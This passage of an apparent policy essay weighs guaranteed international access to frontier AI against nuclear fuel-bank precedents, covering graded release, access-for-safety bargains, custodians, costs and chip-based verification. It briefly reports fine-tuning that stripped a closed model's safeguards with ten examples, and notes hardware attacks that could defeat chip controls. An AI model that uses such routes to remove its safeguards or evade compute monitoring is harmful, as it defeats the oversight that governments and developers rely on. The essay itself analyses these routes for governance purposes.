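3. Restriction misses the real weakness, which is fine-tuning. Researchers removed the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model through its API with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents.
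4. Weights are files, and files spread. The United States failed to stop the export of strong encryption in the 1990s for the same reason.

Gomes concludes that restriction alone makes dangerous use harder to see without reducing it much. He proposes building controls into new AI chips, which would keep signed records of large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved machines and lose some functions if they failed to report regularly.

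The first premise is well supported, but it only explains why states want open weights and doesn't show that publishing them is safe. The evidence for the second is much weaker. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that their staff used forbidden public AI tools. The smuggling was a response to chip controls and the survey was about workplace rules, so neither shows what users do when a developer withholds a model's weights.

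The third premise equates two unequal risks, because a provider can supervise fine-tuning through its API but not the fine-tuning of a downloaded model. The fourth premise is convincing for models that are already public but weaker for unreleased ones. A programmer can write encryption software from published mathematics, while building a rival to a frontier model takes a huge training run.

Gomes's argument is more compatible with centrally held models than its title suggests. He objects to restriction without a supervised alternative, and he expects subsidised access through monitored cloud services to keep more users under supervision. A state with dependable API access on fair terms has such an alternative. He also grants that limits can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities. The chip controls he proposes might be vulnerable to physical attacks like TEE.fail, and chips already in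 use would lack them.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose graded release. Developers would publish most models openly, but only after testing them against agreed standards. If a model crossed a danger threshold but was valuable for science, developers would let vetted researchers download it, much as medical databases share patient data. Others could use it in a closed environment without getting the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never be safe enough to publish, which would leave most of the world without them.

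The case for grading is that a developer can publish a withheld model later but can't recall a published one. Grading is hard to enforce, because the least cautious capable developer decides what everyone can download. Özcan and colleagues themselves describe one company restricting a model for safety reasons while another published a similarly capable one. Models that only vetted users can download can also leak, as Meta's LLaMA did within a week.

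Both sides found support in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

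On balance, graded release is the better rule for the few models with exceptional hacking or biological abilities. Gomes is right that it will fail if states left without those models get nothing in return. Neither rule works unless the Chinese developers follow it. Even the American government's voluntary reviews reportedly don't cover open models so far.

### When a few months matter

Even if Kemp is right that most states could build centrifuges, each would need years to do it. In AI, a single company can give every state the same ability on the same day by publishing a model's weights. A uranium supplier can therefore offer roughly the same bargain for decades, while an AI supplier has to keep offering better models than the ones states can download.

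For translation, letters and records, it hardly matters that open models lag the best models by four to seven months. An office that was satisfied with the best model in spring can use an equally good open one by winter.

The lag matters most in cybersecurity, where it gives defenders with frontier access time to repair flaws. A state without that access loses that time but faces the same attackers afterwards. Some defenders are already short of time because software developers often publish a repair in their source code before the update reaches users. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn such repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

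In research and industry, the value of a lead in AI depends on how long testing and manufacturing take. Leicht points out that finding a new material a few months early means little if a product takes two years to reach the market. If AI also speeds up testing and manufacturing, the leader can start each round of improvements earlier, and its advantage may compound. This will probably happen first in AI research, because developers use their best models to build the next ones.

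A few months is not enough time to prepare a vaccine, so the important question in biology is whether anyone publishes a dangerous model at all. AISI's figures cover only hacking, and AISI warns against applying them to other abilities.

The lag could grow if American companies kept their best models for internal use or made distillation much harder. It could also grow if China stopped its companies from publishing weights, a possibility Özcan and colleagues raise. Access to frontier models would then be more valuable, so suppliers could demand stricter pledges. Central control would also work better because dangerous abilities would stay with the holders for longer. But more states would resent the terms, and a joint project would look more attractive but be harder to carry out.

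If the lag shrank to a few weeks, states would have little reason to accept any conditions, and defenders would have almost no time to prepare. Leicht argues that even a steady four months would limit American companies' exclusive sales and the time American defenders have to prepare. At the lags measured in 2026, a supplier can probably get a state to accept rules on how it uses a frontier model, but not to promise that it will run no other model.

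## Designs for guaranteed international access to AI

AI has no equivalent of the IAEA's fuel bank. A state that relies on a foreign frontier model usually depends on a company's ordinary terms of business, which the company can change and its government can override. Several proposals since 2023 set out firmer arrangements. Some would give states a share in a joint project or offer them access in return for accepting safety rules. Others would have states pay for access partly with data centres and cheap electricity.

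### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading Western AI companies train frontier models together. Members might include Britain, several EU countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. They would share the cost, which he expects to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. The data centre would be in the United States, and the American security services would guard it.

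Members could use the finished model in two ways. They could send requests through an API to the partnership's own computers, which keeps the weights in one place. Or the partnership could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each member state, which would adapt the model to local needs and run an API for that country. According to Belfield, the first method makes theft and misuse less likely, while the second may give faster answers and suit members that want the weights themselves.

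Belfield compares the second method to a central enrichment plant that makes low-enriched uranium and ships it to power stations, and to the pool of nuclear material that Eisenhower proposed. In this comparison, the training cluster is the enrichment plant, the weights are the fuel and the answers are the electricity. It fits the economics, since training a model takes far more equipment than running it, but it understates the danger, because a licensee could remove a model's safeguards far more easily than a state could enrich reactor fuel further. Belfield therefore wants an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, to make sure that licensees don't copy the model or train it to do dangerous things.

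Members other than the United States would have little control over the project. Belfield expects the United States to make the main decisions and to notify or consult the others, because voting could lead to deadlock or leave the Americans outvoted. An unhappy member could leave, but it would presumably lose its access. A threat to leave would carry more weight from the Netherlands or Taiwan, which make equipment and chips that the project needs, than from a member that contributes only money. Belfield ranks the partnership above a private or purely American project on legitimacy, safety and peaceful intent, but below both on feasibility. He leaves open what poorer countries outside the alliance could offer in exchange for access.

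### Access in return for safety rules

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative that could admit more countries. Governments and companies would run it jointly. It could develop models, or buy access from existing developers and pass it on to countries that the market serves badly. Ho and colleagues name the IAEA's fuel bank and the Atomic Development Authority of 1946 as precedents, along with Gavi, which negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poor countries.

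Membership could be a reward for regulating AI more strictly or limiting its military use. The Collaborative might exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, and it would restrict the movement of its model weights. Ho and colleagues are unsure whether this would work. A model strong enough to protect members against dangerous AI could also do exceptional harm if misused. And countries that lack infrastructure and trained staff might gain little from access alone.

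In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) suggests an agreement under which members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from non-members. A recipient could choose among subsidised access to models, help in adapting them, reserved computing capacity, and cash. O'Keefe warns that a recipient must not be able to abandon the agreement and keep what it has received. A state that left could keep any weights or chips it had been given. Its API access could be cut off, although it would keep whatever it had distilled from the answers.

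Such offers could also affect competition between states. Dennis, Manning and colleagues explain in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025) that a state which trusts a promise of shared benefits has less reason to rush out a risky model of its own. But shared technology could bring a trailing state close enough to the leaders that it decides to compete. This is an argument for sharing a model's answers rather than the technology itself, because answers help a state's economy more than its AI laboratories.

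Participants in the workshop that Stanford FSI summarised in 2026 considered a similar American offer of assured access in return for safety commitments. They doubted that other countries would trust American promises, and thought the bargain would work best with countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. Many governments also worry more about jobs and dependence than about catastrophic misuse, so they may see the safety commitments only as a concession they make to get access.

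### Leicht's import deals

Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, treats access mainly as a question of trade. He wants governments to negotiate long-term agreements with American developers. Each agreement would cover what the government buys for itself and guarantee terms for the country's businesses. He separates three dangers, each with its own remedy:

- A developer may raise its prices or weaken its product. Buyers can protect themselves by building systems that let them switch models.
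- Developers may divert scarce computers to their own training runs or domestic customers. Buying from data centres in several countries reduces this risk.
- The supplier may cut a country off altogether. Leicht suggests secure domestic data centres for national security work and a second-rank developer, such as Mistral, as a shared fallback.

In *Cut Off*, Leicht proposes a way to make suppliers keep their promises. A state would offer an American company cheap or guaranteed electricity for a data centre on its territory, and the company would guarantee access to frontier models. If the company broke its promise, the state could cut the power and leave the company with an expensive building it couldn't use. If the US government ordered access cut off, American companies with money at stake would lobby against the order.

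A supplier's data centre on its territory gives the recipient state something to withhold, but it probably wouldn't stop a determined government from cutting off access. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models within hours when ordered to do so under threat of criminal penalties. A company facing such penalties would also accept the loss of a foreign data centre. The investment is more likely to shorten a cut-off than to prevent one.

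### The parts of an AI access guarantee

A guarantee has to settle six questions, and the four designs answer most of them differently.

| | Belfield | Ho and colleagues | O'Keefe | Leicht |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The partnership, or licensees in member states | The Collaborative, or developers under contract | Mainly private developers | American developers |
| What triggers release | Membership | Membership | Membership | A contract |
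| Who judges eligibility | Mainly the United States | Not settled | The member states | The developer and, in practice, the US government |
| Who pays | Member governments and companies | Member states and development programmes | The states that gain most from AI | The importing state, partly with data centres or energy |
| What the recipient pledges | Certified regulation of frontier AI | Stricter regulation or limits on military use | Safety rules and help with export controls | Payment and good terms for data centres |
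| Who checks the pledge | An International AI Agency | Possibly a separate monitoring body | Inspectors, other members and national intelligence agencies | The parties to the contract |

All four designs provide a regular supply. The IAEA's bank is a backup, and a backup needs a rule for when to open, which none of the four has. The bank requires a state to try every other source first, which would be too slow for an AI service that can stop in an evening. An AI reserve could open automatically. If a model named in the agreement became unavailable to a state for 24 hours, and the state had not broken its promises, the custodian would start serving that state and investigate afterwards. If the supplier had recalled the model as unsafe, the custodian would serve the previous version until someone had checked the fault.

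The reserve would also need an export licence that the supplier's government could not revoke, for the same reason that the IAEA wanted uranium free of export vetoes. The United States would therefore have to grant the licence when it handed over the weights, before any dispute began.

Suppliers have so far judged eligibility themselves. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria from using their chatbots, according to Dennis and colleagues. The US government then wrote a rule that sorted every country into three groups. As the Carnegie Endowment describes it, close allies faced almost no limits on buying advanced chips or storing powerful models, countries under arms embargoes could not buy the chips, and most others fell in between. The Trump administration moved to repeal the rule before it took effect in May 2025. Under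 that rule, a state could at least look up its group. Under the executive order of June 2026, a classified threshold determines which new models the government sees first, as RUSI notes, so a foreign buyer can't tell in advance which ones the process will delay.

### Why an AI reserve can't be a warehouse

Leicht points out that nobody can stockpile AI capability. Besides the weights and the computers, an AI reserve would need electricity, engineers to run and defend it, and a steady supply of newer models.

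Access to newer models is the hardest part to guarantee. In 2026 the best open-weight models were about four to seven months behind on most tests. If a custodian stored a copy of the best model in January and the supplier then stopped sending updates, anyone could probably download a model about as good by August. The fuel bank's three reloads would run a large reactor for about three years, whereas an AI reserve without updates would keep its advantage over open-weight models for only about half a year.

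Regular updates would solve this while the state and its supplier were on good terms. But each update would be a new delivery of weights, which the supplier could refuse and a thief could try to intercept. The state would therefore have to treat the reserve as a temporary backup to gain time.

The reserve would also have to serve many countries at once. The June 2026 order cut off every foreign user on the same evening, so a reserve built for one state would have been overwhelmed. Spare computers are also hard to find. Leicht reports that Anthropic was so short of capacity that it looked for deals with less busy data centres, including one with its rival xAI. Between emergencies, a custodian could use the expensive chips for university research or open-weight models rather than leave them idle.

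### What a year of access would cost

Suppose that in a country of 10 million people, 300,000 public employees use a frontier model for office work, and another 10,000 programmers, analysts and security staff use AI agents. They work 250 days a year. The price is $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, consistent with the 7 cents that a typical request to Claude Fable 5 cost at launch.

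| | Office work | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| Requests per user per day | 20 | 200 |
| Tokens per request | 2,000 in, 1,000 out | 50,000 in, 2,000 out |
| Tokens per day | 18 billion | 104 billion |
| Price per request | $0.07 | $0.60 |
| Cost per year | $105 million | $300 million |

The total is $405 million a year, about three quarters of it for the 10,000 specialists. The number of requests is the least certain assumption. Discounts for repeated text could cut the agents' share sharply, because an agent resends much of the same material at every step. Moving the office work to an open-weight model would save up to $105 million. But Leicht argues that access to the best models has been getting more expensive, even though the price of any given level of ability falls quickly.

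The bill is about $40 per inhabitant, which a rich country could easily afford. In countries the World Bank classes as low-income, average income is $1,145 a year or less, so the same service would cost at least 3.5 percent of national income. Dennis and colleagues calculate that even one ChatGPT Plus subscription, at $20 a month in January 2025, would cost at least a fifth of an average income there.

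Someone else would have to pay much of the bill for these countries. Dennis and colleagues suggest that donors could subsidise access as they subsidise vaccines, or that companies could charge poorer countries less, though customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. Export credit is another option, but the American export credit agency approved less than $8 million for AI purchases between January 2020 and September 2023, enough for about a week of the service in this example.

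The same figures give a rough size for a reserve. If all the work fell within eight hours, the computers would have to read about 3.9 million tokens a second and write about 350,000. Suppose a machine with eight chips can either read 50,000 tokens a second or write 5,000. The country would then need

3,900,000 ÷ 50,000 + 350,000 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 148 machines,

or about 1,200 chips. At $100,000 per chip, including its share of the data centre, they would cost about $120 million. If each chip and its cooling used 2 kilowatts, the site would need 2.4 megawatts. The speeds are assumptions, and a very large model could be several times slower. A reserve for 20 such countries would cost about $2.4 billion on these figures, or 16 times what donors gave for the IAEA's bank, before paying for staff, electricity or the model itself.

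### Three possible custodians

The custodian could be the company that trained the model, a neutral state or an international body.

| Custodian | Independence from the supplier's government | Security of the weights | Speed of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company under contract | Low | Best of the three, with no extra copy | Immediate, if its government allows |
| Neutral host state | Moderate | Depends on the host | Slower, because each update needs a delivery |
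| International body | High in its decisions, lower in its supplies | Depends on its staff and on the host of its computers | Probably slowest |

A company can update its service immediately and doesn't have to send the weights to another custodian. But it has to obey its own government, and foreign customers may have to wait even without a ban. Australia waited two months for access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI. Here's why*.

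Kazakhstan hosts the nuclear fuel bank, which suggests that a neutral country could host AI for other states, but none of the proposals develops that option. The host would need computing capacity, and the United States, China and the EU together have about 95 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to figures from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Most hosts would have to import American chips, so the United States would keep some influence. The host could also seize the machines. Leicht writes that many countries outside the United States haven't started to think about securing their data centres. Sealed hardware would make it harder for the host to copy the weights, but a determined state might still succeed.

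An international body would be the most credible judge of who deserves access, but it would still get its models from a company, and its computers would be on some state's territory. Governments would also need time to set it up. The fuel bank received its uranium more than 13 years after the first offer of money. A multinational staff would bring more people near the weights, and Belfield expects even a project limited to close allies to be less secure than a national one.

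No custodian does well on all three counts, so it makes sense to divide the work. The company could keep the weights and run the service, while an international official decided which states were eligible and when supply had failed. The supplier's government would promise in advance to license the service to any state the official had approved. Russia's reserve at Angarsk works roughly this way, since the IAEA's Director General decides and Russia must deliver. In both cases, nobody can force the supplier's government to keep its word, so recipients of the AI service would still need an open-weight model on their own machines as a backup.

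### The counterpart of giving up enrichment

Belfield, O'Keefe, and Ho and colleagues mostly ask recipients to regulate frontier AI. This is closer to accepting nuclear safeguards than to giving up enrichment, because a state with approved rules could still train its own models. A pledge closer to giving up enrichment would require the state to ban training runs above a set amount of computing, and to ban anyone from publishing or passing on the weights of models above a set level of ability.

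Several governments already use 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetical operations as the level at which a training run deserves extra scrutiny, Belfield reports. Suppose each chip in the example country's reserve could do 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second. A run of that size on all 1,200 chips would take

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (1,200 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 83 million seconds,

or about two years and eight months. A state could therefore have enough chips to serve its whole civil service and still be a long way from training a frontier model. Uranium is much less forgiving, since the plant that feeds one reactor could do the enrichment for about 15 gun-type bombs a year.

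This margin would shrink as training became more efficient. In 2023 Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued, after two years the same chips could match the result of today's 10<sup>26</sup> run in about three months, and after four years in ten days. A fixed threshold would soon permit the models it was meant to prevent. Governments could lower it every year, but it would then restrict more and more harmless work. A limit on training runs also does little about distillation or fine-tuning, which need much less computing.

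### Checking the pledge through chips and data centres

Inspectors could begin by counting chips. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity, recording every sale in a registry and auditing owners at random. Large data centres would report how they used their chips. An auditor could also send coded challenges to random chips, and a late reply would suggest that the chip was busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use without seeing what it was computing, so a health ministry, for example, could keep its records private.

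The time a chip takes to reply can also limit how far away it could be. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers within 10 milliseconds, it must be less than 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A chip smuggled from Europe to China could not answer a European server in time.

Belfield describes three further controls that manufacturers could build into chips:

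- **Networking limits** slow the connections between chips, so that owners can't easily link thousands of them for a large training run.
- **Remote enforcement** makes a chip slow down or stop unless another party regularly sends it a signed permission.
- **Multiparty control** lets a training run start only after several parties have approved it.

Networking limits suit an access bargain best, because chips with slow connections could still run models. However, these limits might only delay training. In one experiment that Belfield cites, training a small model across separate sites was 1.7 to 2.3 times slower, which a patient government could accept. The slowdown may be greater for frontier models, which are much larger.

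Remote enforcement would undermine the guarantee if the supplier alone held the key, because a state that lost access to an American model could lose the use of its reserve computers too. Multiparty control could be adapted to avoid this. The United States, the recipient and an international body would each hold a key, and any two could keep the chips running.

Most of this equipment doesn't exist yet in a form that inspectors could rely on. O'Keefe says nobody knows how well such controls would withstand a well-funded adversary, and he points out that nuclear inspections took decades to develop. The rule against releasing weights is even harder to enforce. Everyone can see when a developer publishes a model's weights, but by then it's too late to stop the release, and a private handover may leave no trace.

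### Objections to asking for the pledge

Dennis and colleagues warn that a ban on competing models could stop a country from ever building its own AI industry. If the supplier then broke its promise, the recipient could be worse off than if it had never signed. The supplier could resume exports later, but the recipient couldn't quickly develop the engineers and companies it had gone without. A fair agreement would release the recipient from the ban as soon as the supplier stopped serving it, though the recipient would still have lost years of development.

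Most countries could not afford a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so they would also give up little by making the pledge, and their pledges would matter least. South Korea, Japan and France have their own AI developers and would give up much more. Gulf states with money and energy for huge data centres have less reason for accepting a limit on AI than the United Arab Emirates had for giving up enrichment in 2009.

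Some American proposals would add to their suspicion. CNAS (2025), an American research organisation, recommends offering other countries useful AI applications to reduce their demand for frontier computing of their own. It also wants safeguards on data centres in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to ensure that neither country overtakes the United States. That is a reasonable aim for the United States, but it has more to do with staying ahead than with preventing disasters, and a recipient could fairly ask which of these purposes its pledge was meant to serve.

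A pledge that also bound the suppliers would answer much of this objection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and dangerous research but preserve access to current AI. Like the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, this would require the most from the countries furthest ahead. It would also make a reserve easier to maintain, because a stored model would become outdated more slowly. But each leading country would have to trust the other to stop.

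Other states are unlikely to promise not to train large models until the leaders accept such limits. They might more readily agree to report large training runs, protect any weights they receive and not pass them on, because a state can keep these promises and still develop its own AI.
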